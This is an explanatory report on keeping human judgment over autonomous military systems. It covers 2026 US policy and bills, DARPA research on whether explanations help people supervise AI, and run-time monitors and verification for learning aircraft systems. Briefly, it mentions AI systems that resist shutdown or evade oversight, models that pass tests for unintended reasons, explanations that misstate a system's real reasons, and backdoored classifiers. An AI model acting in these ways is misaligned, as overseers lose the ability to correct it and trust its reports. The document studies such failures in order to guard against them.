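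Neither condition requires that a person be able to veto an attack. A drone that nobody can call back could meet both if it held fire for the right reasons and a commander understood it well. Human approval doesn't guarantee that either is met, because an operator might approve forty strikes an hour without looking. The account is therefore a better guide to human judgment than labels such as "in the loop," but it worries people who want someone to be able to stop the machine when its designers have got the reasons wrong.

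Britain's Ministry of Defence governs its use of AI, from office software to weapons, through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), rather than the philosophers' conditions. JSP 936 turns the ministry's ethical principles, including human responsibility and understanding, into duties for project teams and senior officers. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". An auditor can check whether a team has assessed the ethical risks and whether a named officer answers for them, and would fail a project with no records. But a weapon can fail the "context-appropriate" requirement only after someone has described the context and the involvement it calls for, so the British wording has the same gap as the American wording.

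### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The memorandum is intended to speed up the adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each word, but it never uses the phrase "human judgment".

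The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct the system when necessary. The swarm failed to meet this definition during the six minutes when its commander could not recall the quadcopters. But the definition sets no time limit and does not specify who does the monitoring, so software that monitored other software and shut it down would meet it with no person involved.

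Some of the other definitions are more useful to a tester than others. Engineers have long known how to measure reliability, which means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not built for, but the memorandum does not specify the level. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" toward given objectives, which comes closest to what AI companies do when they train a model. It is probably the hardest of the four to test, because a model can behave well in every trial for reasons its trainers did not intend. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI, which were to be published only "where appropriate".

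The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic had fallen out, partly over the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

Two former officials played down the break with earlier policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasized "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Horowitz, whose office had rewritten the directive in 2023, saw more continuity than change and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive. Still, how the safeguards work in practice will depend heavily on the details of the new directive.

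Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried. In a letter of June 12, which the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published, he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for information about any revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or limit human judgment. His six questions asked:

- how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or targeting advice from AI, from causing friendly fire;
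- whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries might use incidents with such weapons to cost the United States its foreign bases and overflight rights;
- how it was balancing speed against the risk that an enemy would manipulate a weapon into hitting friends or civilians;
- what protected civilians in countries that host US forces;
- whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory;
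- which staff were working to prevent and respond to civilian harm.

The questions are mostly about consequences. None is about what level of human judgment a given weapon requires, which might have been the hardest question for the Pentagon to answer.

The new directive was due on September 3, but in early December the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Work on the weapons meanwhile continued. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the target date for a new command for drones and robots to begin operating.

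### What Congress proposed

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal duty. The draft tries to spell out that standard, mostly through features an inspector can look for. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack. They would also need a fail-safe that enables manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how the weapons selected targets.

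The draft's broadest ban would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A separate ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is more definite because it names the decision.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. That bill does define two levels of human judgment. A weapon is at Level 1 if it would pose little or no risk to human life or safety if it failed to act as designed, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The levels are based on danger and don't describe anything that a person does, and the review that follows is the same for both. A tester could therefore assign a weapon to a level without learning how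 much human judgment that level requires.

The committee also took substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the context in which a weapon operates, to supervise and stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. This definition is much closer to something an examiner could test. But the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers build a drone without a recall button, they can argue that recall is not appropriate given its design.

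Kelly's bill sets stronger procedural requirements. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify each weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision. An independent team would first try to jam and deceive it. Within 18 months, the director's office would publish test standards, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The services would report failures and near misses, including breakdowns between person and machine that affect an operator's control, to a central repository. Over time, these reports could show how often operators tried and failed to stop a weapon.

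Other proposals would change which systems are covered. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* would count a weapon as autonomous if it can "identify, select, or engage" targets without an operator, whereas the directive's definition uses "select and engage". With "or", the drone that follows and strikes the truck its operator marked could count as autonomous, because it carries out the engagement alone. An amendment that Representative Valerie Foushee submitted to the House Rules Committee covers advanced AI systems that the Secretary of Defense finds to pose an unacceptable risk to human control. These include any system that has shown it can resist shutdown or evade oversight. Legal texts rarely name failures like these that a laboratory could try to produce.

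The Coons-Reed bill has an unusual exception for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The Secretary of Defense could exempt such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than an alternative under continuous human supervision, provided that no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. To justify that finding, the Pentagon would have to test both kinds of weapon on the same task and count the errors of each. The supervised weapon could make more errors, for example if tired operators vetoed good decisions and let bad ones through.

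The bill's final wording was still open on October 22, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include robust safeguards. Under the committee's draft, the office of the director of operational test and evaluation would check that weapons work as anticipated against a thinking enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

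## Do explanations help people supervise a machine?

Senator Kelly's bill would require people to supervise weapons, which is easier for someone who understands why a weapon acts as it does. DARPA's explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid researchers to build learning systems that give users reasons for their decisions. Its aim, according to the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI. In the program's studies, explanations could help people describe a system, and a structured review helped them find more of its flaws. There is much weaker evidence that explanations help a supervisor reject a bad decision.

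### From explanation to performance

In a November 2017 update, Gunning illustrated the aim with software that labels a photograph "cat" with a probability of 0.93. He wanted it to add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. Eleven teams were working on such explanations by then, using three broad methods. Some modified neural networks to learn features people could recognize. Others used more structured models, such as models of cause and effect. Others used model induction, in which they experimented with a trained system as a black box and built a simpler model that imitated it.

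DARPA chose the program's two test problems, the analyst's and the drone operator's, because each pairs a branch of machine learning with a military job. The analyst's problem applies classification to intelligence analysis, and the operator's applies reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a score, to autonomous systems. Five teams worked only on the analyst's problem, three only on the operator's, and three on both.

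A separate team at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida studied the psychology of explanation. Its members were Clancey, Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein and Shane Mueller, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. The team summarized psychological theories for the developers and helped the evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, decide what to measure, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (2019). Aha worked at the laboratory and also co-wrote its report on the first round of evaluations. The evaluator was therefore independent of the teams that built the systems, but less independent of the program's manager.

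The psychologists assumed that an explanation improves a user's mental model of the system. They expected the better model to improve her performance and to replace her initial trust or mistrust with appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, which matches the system's real competence. Suppose a drone's software reports that the drone turned east to avoid gusts over a ridge. The operator learns to expect such turns in high wind and stops vetoing them. If she also learns that the software handles power lines badly, she vetoes more routes near them. The drone then brings back more photographs and hits fewer wires.

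The 2017 update shows this chain as a diagram with tests attached. Independent judges check an explanation against criteria for a good one, and users rate how satisfying it is. A comprehension test measures the user's mental model, and a performance test measures the result. The diagram has no test for trust, although the program's list of measures includes trust. Trust is the hardest part of the chain to score because the right amount depends on how good the system is.

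### Measuring satisfaction and understanding

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand a system. Its questionnaire asks users to rate statements about an explanation, such as that it seems complete or has sufficient detail. One statement is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the software. Agreement with this statement is weak evidence that a user can judge when to trust the software, since people who trust a system too much presumably also believe they judge it well.

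To check the questionnaire, the psychologists asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting, mostly researchers, to rate how necessary each statement was. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on the group, around the 0.50 that the psychologists cite as the critical value. They then asked eight volunteers to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but it fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance because there were so few volunteers.

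Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but they showed at most that it can distinguish careful explanations from sparse ones that contain irrelevant details and errors. The volunteers could also check the explanations against some everyday knowledge of cruise control, whereas a drone operator has no such knowledge of a neural network.

Asking a user to predict what the system will do tests understanding more directly. Hoffman and colleagues recommend also asking how confident she is and why, because a correct guess can rest on bad reasoning. They also recommend using more than one test, and cite two studies. St.-Cyr and Burns (2002) found that people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do. Berry and Broadbent (1984) found that people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it.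 The second finding is a problem for the chain, because it means good performance doesn't show that the user has a good mental model.

Researchers had seldom run such tests before the program. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the psychology team's literature review, reported that few studies had looked at mental models directly. Some had instead used a workload questionnaire, although the field broadly agreed that users' understanding was crucial.

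### Four ways to explain one agent

Oregon State University's team wanted to build explanations for test pilots who decide whether to accept an autonomous system, but its first large experiment used students and a simple computer game. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. About four in five had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games.

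In the game, software controls a tank surrounded by four objects, such as enemy forts and friendly towns, and must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its own side takes damage. The software, called the agent, learned over 30,000 games to estimate the future score from each possible attack. It made six separate estimates, for example one for destroying enemy forts and one for damaging friendly forts, and added them up:

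Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an attack and Q is the expected future score. The agent chooses the attack with the highest total. Suppose it expects attacking the northern fort to earn 100 points from destroying enemy forts and −40 from damage to friendly ones, and attacking the southern fort to earn 70 and −5. The totals are 60 and 65, so it attacks the southern fort. The separate scores show that it chose this fort because it expected less damage to friendly forts.

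The researchers split participants into four groups. One saw these estimates as "reward bars". Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect an estimate. The researchers made these maps by altering one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much the estimate changed. A third group saw both explanations, and a control group saw neither.

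Each participant worked through 14 decisions in a session of about two hours. They predicted the agent's attack, then saw what it did along with any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the agent made decisions. The researchers graded these descriptions against a rubric with four basic concepts, each worth 25%.

On the written test, the group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = .005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. Participants also learned different things from the two explanations. Those who saw saliency maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Reward bars revealed a flaw in the agent's estimates, which included large penalties for hitting friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants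 pointed out this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars.

In the predictions, by contrast, no group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best group changed from one decision to the next. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while people in the control group could apply a simple rule, such as "the agent attacks the weakest enemy." The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

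People did worst when the agent's choice was counterintuitive. At two such decisions, every group scored no better than chance, and everyone who saw only reward bars got one of the two wrong. This is a serious problem for supervision, because operators most need to foresee a drone's behavior when it is about to do something they would not have done.

The written test and the predictions were both meant to measure participants' mental models, but a program manager's conclusion would have depended on which one was used. Participants given two explanations did better on the written test than those given none, but the predictions showed no consistent benefit. The game was simple and participants had only 14 decisions to learn from, so the experiment does not show whether test pilots with weeks of practice would predict better.

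Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no model of its world. They then built a second agent, described in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, that plans by predicting future states of a game. In a study of 22 people, the 11 who saw explanations of its planning made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 whose explanations included no predictions of the future. People made more use of the planning explanations, but a count of comments doesn't measure how well they understood the agent.

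### After-action review

The Oregon State team saw that participants who were given an explanation still had to understand the agent and invent a procedure for studying it. The team borrowed a procedure called after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s as a structured way for soldiers to discuss an exercise.

The version for AI has seven steps. A facilitator defines the task and explains the agent's objective. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen, and the person assessing the agent records what happened, why, and what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from the decisions as a whole. In early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants said the procedure helped them organize their thoughts.

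Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested whether it also helped them find flaws. The 65 participants knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They watched the planning agent lose a game in which two AI players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The game stopped twice, and each time participants looked for problems in a diagram of the agent's reasoning. The diagram showed some of the purchases the agent had considered, the replies it expected and its estimated chance of winning.

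The diagrams contained ten known flaws. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can make only one per round. In another, its estimated chance of winning fell from more than 99% to 0.1% when it bought two soldiers instead of one. The agent had made all these errors on its own, but the researchers exaggerated some of them because people in trial runs could hardly see them.

All participants saw the same diagrams. Half, chosen by coin toss, followed the review procedure, which made them answer extra questions and finish one part of the diagram before moving to another. They could also label the problems they found.

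| Average result | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall: share of the ten flaws found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision: share of reports that identified a flaw | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The review roughly tripled recall, and precision rose too, so people weren't just reporting more of everything. Khanna and colleagues write that people with the review were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. People using the review also spent significantly longer on the task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the extra time. A review may be useful partly because it gets people to look for longer.

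Even with the review, people missed about three-quarters of the flaws, and most of their reports received no credit. This somewhat understates their precision, because a second report of the same flaw also received no credit. The poor results may be partly because the researchers never told participants what counted as a problem. They also limited sessions to two hours, which seems to have been too short.

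Both groups saw explanations, so the experiment measures the value of the procedure, not of explanations. It also tests review after the fact. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on each of the two decisions. An operator with ten seconds to veto a drone's route could not work through seven steps, though she could do so after the flight, as in DARPA's original test problem.

### What DARPA concluded

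Matt Turek of DARPA said in a briefing as the program was ending that about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies (Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*). About 10,800 of them, or 85%, worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who had no researcher checking whether they were paying attention.

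The briefing concludes that users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that don't. It also reports that explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Both findings about performance fit the Oregon State experiment, in which the control group predicted easy decisions well and the group with the most information sometimes did worst. Turek also warned that measures can change over time, which is a reason for caution about results from a single session.

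Turek reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. That would be the most important finding for supervision, but the briefing gives no numbers for it.

Some of the program's clearest successes did not involve an operator supervising a machine. Guided Zoom, a technique from a team at Berkeley, corrects some of an image classifier's mistakes by comparing the parts of an image that the classifier relied on with the evidence it used during training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft, without a user having to read an explanation. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers built a tool for finding image classifiers that someone had secretly trained to fail when a certain pattern appears. A person using it did better than the automated detectors of September 2020. Like the after-action review,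 the tool helps people who are deliberately looking for faults and have time to look.

Researchers at Rutgers and GE Healthcare gave radiologists explanations of an algorithm that looks for collapsed lungs. Each explanation consisted of examples similar to the image in question. According to the briefing, the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. That counts as success on a prediction test, but a radiologist who knows that the algorithm's answer will be "collapsed" still needs independent evidence to judge whether it is right.

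### When a satisfying explanation is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the system's decision. The satisfaction questionnaire doesn't test this, and users usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the drone turned east because of glare on its camera, but its software reports that it was avoiding wind. The operator might find that explanation clear, complete and useful, and give it the highest rating. Her mental model would then be worse than before, because she would expect the drone to fly straight on a calm, sunny day.

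This risk was inherent in some of the program's methods. Model induction explains a system through an imitation of it, so the explanation can be wrong wherever the imitation differs from the system. A team led by Texas A&M planned to make predictions with a deep network and explain them with simpler models. The Berkeley team planned "reflexive" explanations, which arise directly from the model, and "rational" ones, which come from reasoning about the user's beliefs. Fitting an explanation to what a user already believes could make it easier to follow, but it could also make a wrong explanation more convincing.

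Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the factor it cites. If the explanation for the drone's eastward turn is wind, they can repeat the flight in a simulator with no wind. If the drone still turns east, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. The test gets harder when several factors interact, since either wind or glare might make the drone turn. Overseers face a similar problem with the reasoning that language models write before answering.

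The reward bars in the Oregon State game were faithful because they showed the numbers that the agent added up to make its choice. Yet only eight people used them to spot the flaw in those numbers, and people who saw both the bars and the saliency maps were sometimes overwhelmed. Designers can make an explanation easier to use and get higher ratings for clarity by leaving out detail, but this can make the explanation less faithful.

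### Does more trust mean better judgment?

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), the psychology team wrote that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. By that standard, a good explanation of a bad system should lower trust. The program did not always apply this standard in its own summary, which reports as a success that letting users give a self-driving car advice "improves user trust significantly beyond explanations alone". The advice also made the car safer, so some extra trust was justified, but the summary doesn't show whether people trusted the car more only where it drove better. DARPA's air combat program later faced the same problem in flight.

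Many researchers now measure appropriate reliance instead of trust. A person relies appropriately when she follows advice that is right or overrides advice that is wrong. The overall score is the share of decisions in which she does one or the other:

appropriate reliance = (share of advice that is right × how often she follows it) + (share that is wrong × how often she overrides it)

This is better than asking how much she trusts the system, but the total can still mislead. Suppose that 90% of the drone's routes are good, and that the operator accepts 80% of all routes without being able to tell good from bad. Her score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Now the software adds explanations that sound confident, and she accepts 90% of routes, still without being able to tell them apart. Her score rises to 82%, even though she now stops only 10% of the bad routes instead of 20%.

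An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why researchers should report how often people follow correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice. Participants received advice from an AI system, with or without explanations in ordinary language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined piece of advice and by 3.8 points when it split the advice into parts. But they did not help people catch errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement must therefore have come from people following correct advice more often. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

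Splitting the advice into parts made people less likely to override it when it was wrong. The experiment did not involve weapons or vehicles, and its participants may have had less at stake than a drone operator. Still, the result is evidence against Turek's claim that explanations help most when an AI is wrong, at least as a general rule.

Other studies have found that explanations can reduce over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognize when an AI was unreliable. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites another in which software highlighted the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. People agreed with the AI more often overall but over-relied on it less often. Both results suggest that an explanation's effect depends on its form, so a finding about one kind may not hold for another.

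*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the kind of support that works also depends on the task. Its first study reveals an AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages, so researchers can see whether the explanation adds anything. DARPA had treated error correction as extra credit, but this paper recommends judging AI support by people's performance and their ability to recover from errors, as well as by their confidence and trust.

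*AI Knows Best?* notes that people with AI support often do no better than the AI alone, even when they do better than people alone. If an operator with explanations chooses worse routes on average than the drone would by itself, the reason to keep her has to be that she can stop the rare bad routes that could kill someone. To test whether she can, an evaluator has to plant such routes among the ordinary ones and count how many she stops.

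## How can a machine that learns be shown to be safe?

If an operator can't reliably stop a drone from taking a rare bad route, a second machine that catches such routes might help. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, which began in 2017, funded research on such machines and on the evidence that would justify relying on them.

Engineers usually assure a vehicle by designing it to strict standards and then testing it. The program's manager, Sandeep Neema, pointed out in the launch announcement (DARPA, 2017) that this approach assumes that deployed systems "do not learn and evolve". A drone that keeps learning from its flights violates that assumption. Even if engineers freeze its software, tests in a desert may not show that it is safe in a snowy city, because a neural network can behave differently on images unlike those in its training data.

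Counting accidents is another option, but it is slow. To be 95% confident that a drone crashes on fewer than one flight in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 flights without a crash, and they may have to start again after retraining the software. Neema told bidders of a RAND Corporation estimate that testing self-driving cars this way would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulated trials are cheaper, but DARPA thought they gave very little confidence about rare disasters.

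The program's alternative was continual assurance, which engineers keep checking and updating while the machine operates.

### Claims, evidence and conditions

An assurance case begins with a claim, such as "the aircraft will not leave the runway while taxiing." Engineers break this into smaller claims, such as "the brakes work" and "the steering corrects any drift," until a test result or a proof can support each one. Developers of large AI models have since adopted the same form of argument, which they call a safety case.

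A learning-enabled component, a part whose behavior comes from training on data, makes this harder. Neema's briefing contrasts brakes that a driver controls, which engineers can assure, with brakes that respond to a camera and a neural network, which they could not. His solution was conditional evidence, which supports a claim only while certain conditions hold. For the taxiing aircraft, the scheme would work like this:

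1. Engineers state the claim that the aircraft stays on the runway.
2. At design time, they prove that the steering keeps it there if the camera's estimate of its position is never wrong by more than one meter.
3. They build a run-time monitor, a separate mechanism that checks this condition while the aircraft moves.
4. As long as the condition holds, the proof counts as evidence for the claim. Software combines all such evidence into a running measure of confidence.
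5. If the condition fails or confidence drops too low, a guard makes the aircraft do something safe, such as stop.

The third step is harder than it looks because a monitor can check the camera's error only if it has another source of information about the aircraft's position. The aircraft would not need the camera if that source were always reliable.

DARPA wanted the scheme to grow quickly. In Neema's illustrative targets, the tools would handle systems with 20 dimensions (quantities that describe the system's state, such as its speed) in the first phase, 40 in the second and 100 in the third. The number of learned components would rise from one or two simple ones to between four and six complex ones, and the assurance case would grow from 10 pieces of conditional evidence to 1,000. Meeting these targets would show that the tools can handle larger problems, but even a large assurance case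 with sound evidence could lack the evidence needed to prevent an accident.

### Proving things about a neural network

Engineers follow the DO-178C standard to show that ordinary aircraft software does what its requirements call for and nothing else, partly by checking that their tests exercise all of the code. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* why this approach doesn't work for a neural network. Nothing in the network's code corresponds to a requirement, because its behavior depends on numbers set during training. Running all of the code in tests also proves little, since almost any single image does that.

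Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every input in a defined set, instead of a sample. One common method feeds ranges through the network in place of single numbers. Suppose that one artificial neuron computes

output = max(0, 2x − y)

where x and y are the brightness of two pixels. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2, the output must lie between 0.6 and 1.1. A verification program repeats this calculation layer by layer. If the final range stays within the safe limits, the network is safe for every input in the set, including those that nobody tried. If the range goes past the limits, either the network is unsafe or the calculation was too crude, because the ranges tend to widen at each layer. The program can then split the inputs into smaller sets and try again, but a large network may need far too many of them.

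Engineers also have to define the set of inputs. They can easily write "every image within 2% of the brightness of this photograph" as a list of ranges, but nobody knows how to do the same for "every image that a camera might take of a runway".

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) avoids part of this problem by reasoning about everything except the network. It studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for keeping an airplane on the centerline of a taxiway. TaxiNet's 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centerline. The paper models the controller and the plane's motion, and derives assumptions about the network's estimates that are enough to keep the plane safe. Engineers can then test or monitor those assumptions. The model simplifies the plane's motion into jumps between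 separate states, so the proof applies to a real plane only as far as that simplification is accurate.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates probabilities instead. It treats taxiing as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. If the network misjudges a plane's position more often at dusk than in the test images, the calculated risk will be too low.

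### Searching for failures in simulation

Engineers can search for conditions in which a system fails instead of trying to prove that it is safe. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet this way, using a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) introduced in *VERIFAI*.

Boeing supplied the system without telling the researchers at Berkeley which images it was trained on, so they would not know where to look for gaps. The researchers varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the plane's starting position, up to 8 m from the centerline and 30 degrees off course. Each run lasted 30 seconds in a flight simulator, which produced the camera images and moved the plane. To pass, the plane had to come within 1.5 m of the centerline in ten seconds and stay there. The toolkit also scored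 how far each run was from passing or failing, which can guide a search toward failures.

The original system passed just over half of about 4,000 random runs. The researchers then retrained the network on new images, using training sets the same size as Boeing's.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that passed | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
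| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

Some of the original's failures had obvious causes. It did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off where another runway crossed and the markings disappeared. Its trouble on clear afternoons was more puzzling, because the runway was easy to see. The researchers noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results stopped.

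They also replaced the network's estimates with the plane's true position and repeated the failed runs. Every run then passed, so the fault lay in the network and not in the steering, which testers can rarely determine so clearly from a crash on a real runway.

The retrained versions did much better, but the one trained on evenly spread conditions still failed at the crossing, and the researchers had to give the network extra training on images from that stretch. The percentages also depend on the conditions the researchers chose. Pilots rarely start taxiing 8 m off the line, so the failure rate in normal use might be lower. On the other hand, the search did not include snow, and a search like this can't show that no failures are left.

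### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some failures will therefore remain, and a monitor has to catch them as they happen. One sign of a possible failure is an image unlike those in the training data. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes monitors based on conformal anomaly detection. His group at Vanderbilt University evaluated them on airport images, driving data and an underwater vehicle.

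The method first needs a score for how strange an image is. For example, engineers can train a second network to compress runway images and rebuild them. It will usually rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the size of its mistakes can serve as the score. The monitor then compares each new image with a set of familiar ones that it has already scored:

p = share of the familiar images that score at least as strange as the new one

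If 10 of 1,000 familiar images are at least as strange as the new one, p is 0.01. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p falls below 0.05 gives a false alarm on about 5% of familiar images.

That guarantee covers false alarms but not missed dangers. A familiar image can still mislead the network. Some strange images are harmless, such as one with an oddly colored hangar in the background. At ten images a second, a 5% rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images before it stops the plane.

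Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, combined several kinds of evidence. Their monitor, which they built for a drone that taxies by camera, estimates the probability that the aircraft is really within 2 m of the centerline. It uses the camera image, an alarm for strange images, the network's estimates and the aircraft's previous position. It also forecasts the next two seconds, about the time the aircraft would need to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m line. The rule for losing confidence is

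P(true distance from the centerline ≥ 2 m) ≥ 0.3

Asaadi and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulator. In the most striking case, the network had trained only in clear weather but was tested under an overcast sky at 12:15 p.m. When the aircraft was more than 2 m off the line, the network's estimates showed this only 1% of the time, while the monitor detected it 99% of the time. But the monitor also raised the alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit, which would cause many needless stops.

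Engineers used their judgment to set the 30% threshold, balancing safety against stopping too often. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive, and they left the reliability of the monitor's own software to future work. They also designed a display of the probability that could help the crew watching the aircraft for safety decide when to step in, but they do not test this in the paper.

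### Switching to a simple controller

Once a monitor detects a problem, the machine has to do something safe. In a Simplex arrangement, a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the machine, with a simple, verifiable controller as a backup. A monitor switches control to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the simple controller work. The proof holds whatever mistakes the complicated controller, such as a neural network, makes. Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter up when it is about to hit the ground, applies a similar idea to human pilots.

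The following numbers are an illustration. An aircraft taxies by camera and must stay within 10 m of the centerline. At worst it drifts sideways at 2 m per second, and it needs 1.5 seconds to stop. It could therefore drift another 3 m after the brakes come on, and the monitor must act at 7 m:

switching distance = 10 − (2 × 1.5) = 7 m

If the camera's estimate can be wrong by up to 1 m, the aircraft may be at 7 m when the reading is 6 m, so the monitor must act at 6 m. If the monitor checks the position only every half second, the aircraft can drift another meter between checks, so the monitor must act at 5 m.

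In the proof, a monitor reading of less than 5 m means the aircraft is actually less than 6 m from the centerline. By the next check it is less than 7 m away. If the monitor brakes then, the aircraft stops before it reaches 10 m.

All of this depends on the numbers being right. On a wet runway, the aircraft might drift 5 m in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop. It could end up almost 12 m from the centerline, even though every step of the proof is valid. Engineers can add a margin for wet runways, but each margin makes the aircraft stop more often. If they can't put a limit on the camera's error, no switching distance is safe.

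Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace dealt with that last problem by giving the monitor three other ways to find the aircraft's position: GPS, ordinary software that detects the painted line, and measurements of acceleration. The system relied on whichever had the highest confidence. It could order the aircraft to slow down as well as stop, because a slower aircraft needs less distance to stop and has more time to improve its position estimate.

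To simulate a dangerous fault, the team used a network trained only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website for the program's software, presents videos of the demonstration as evidence that the system works. A planted fault is a good test of the switch, but the team knew in advance what kind of fault to expect.

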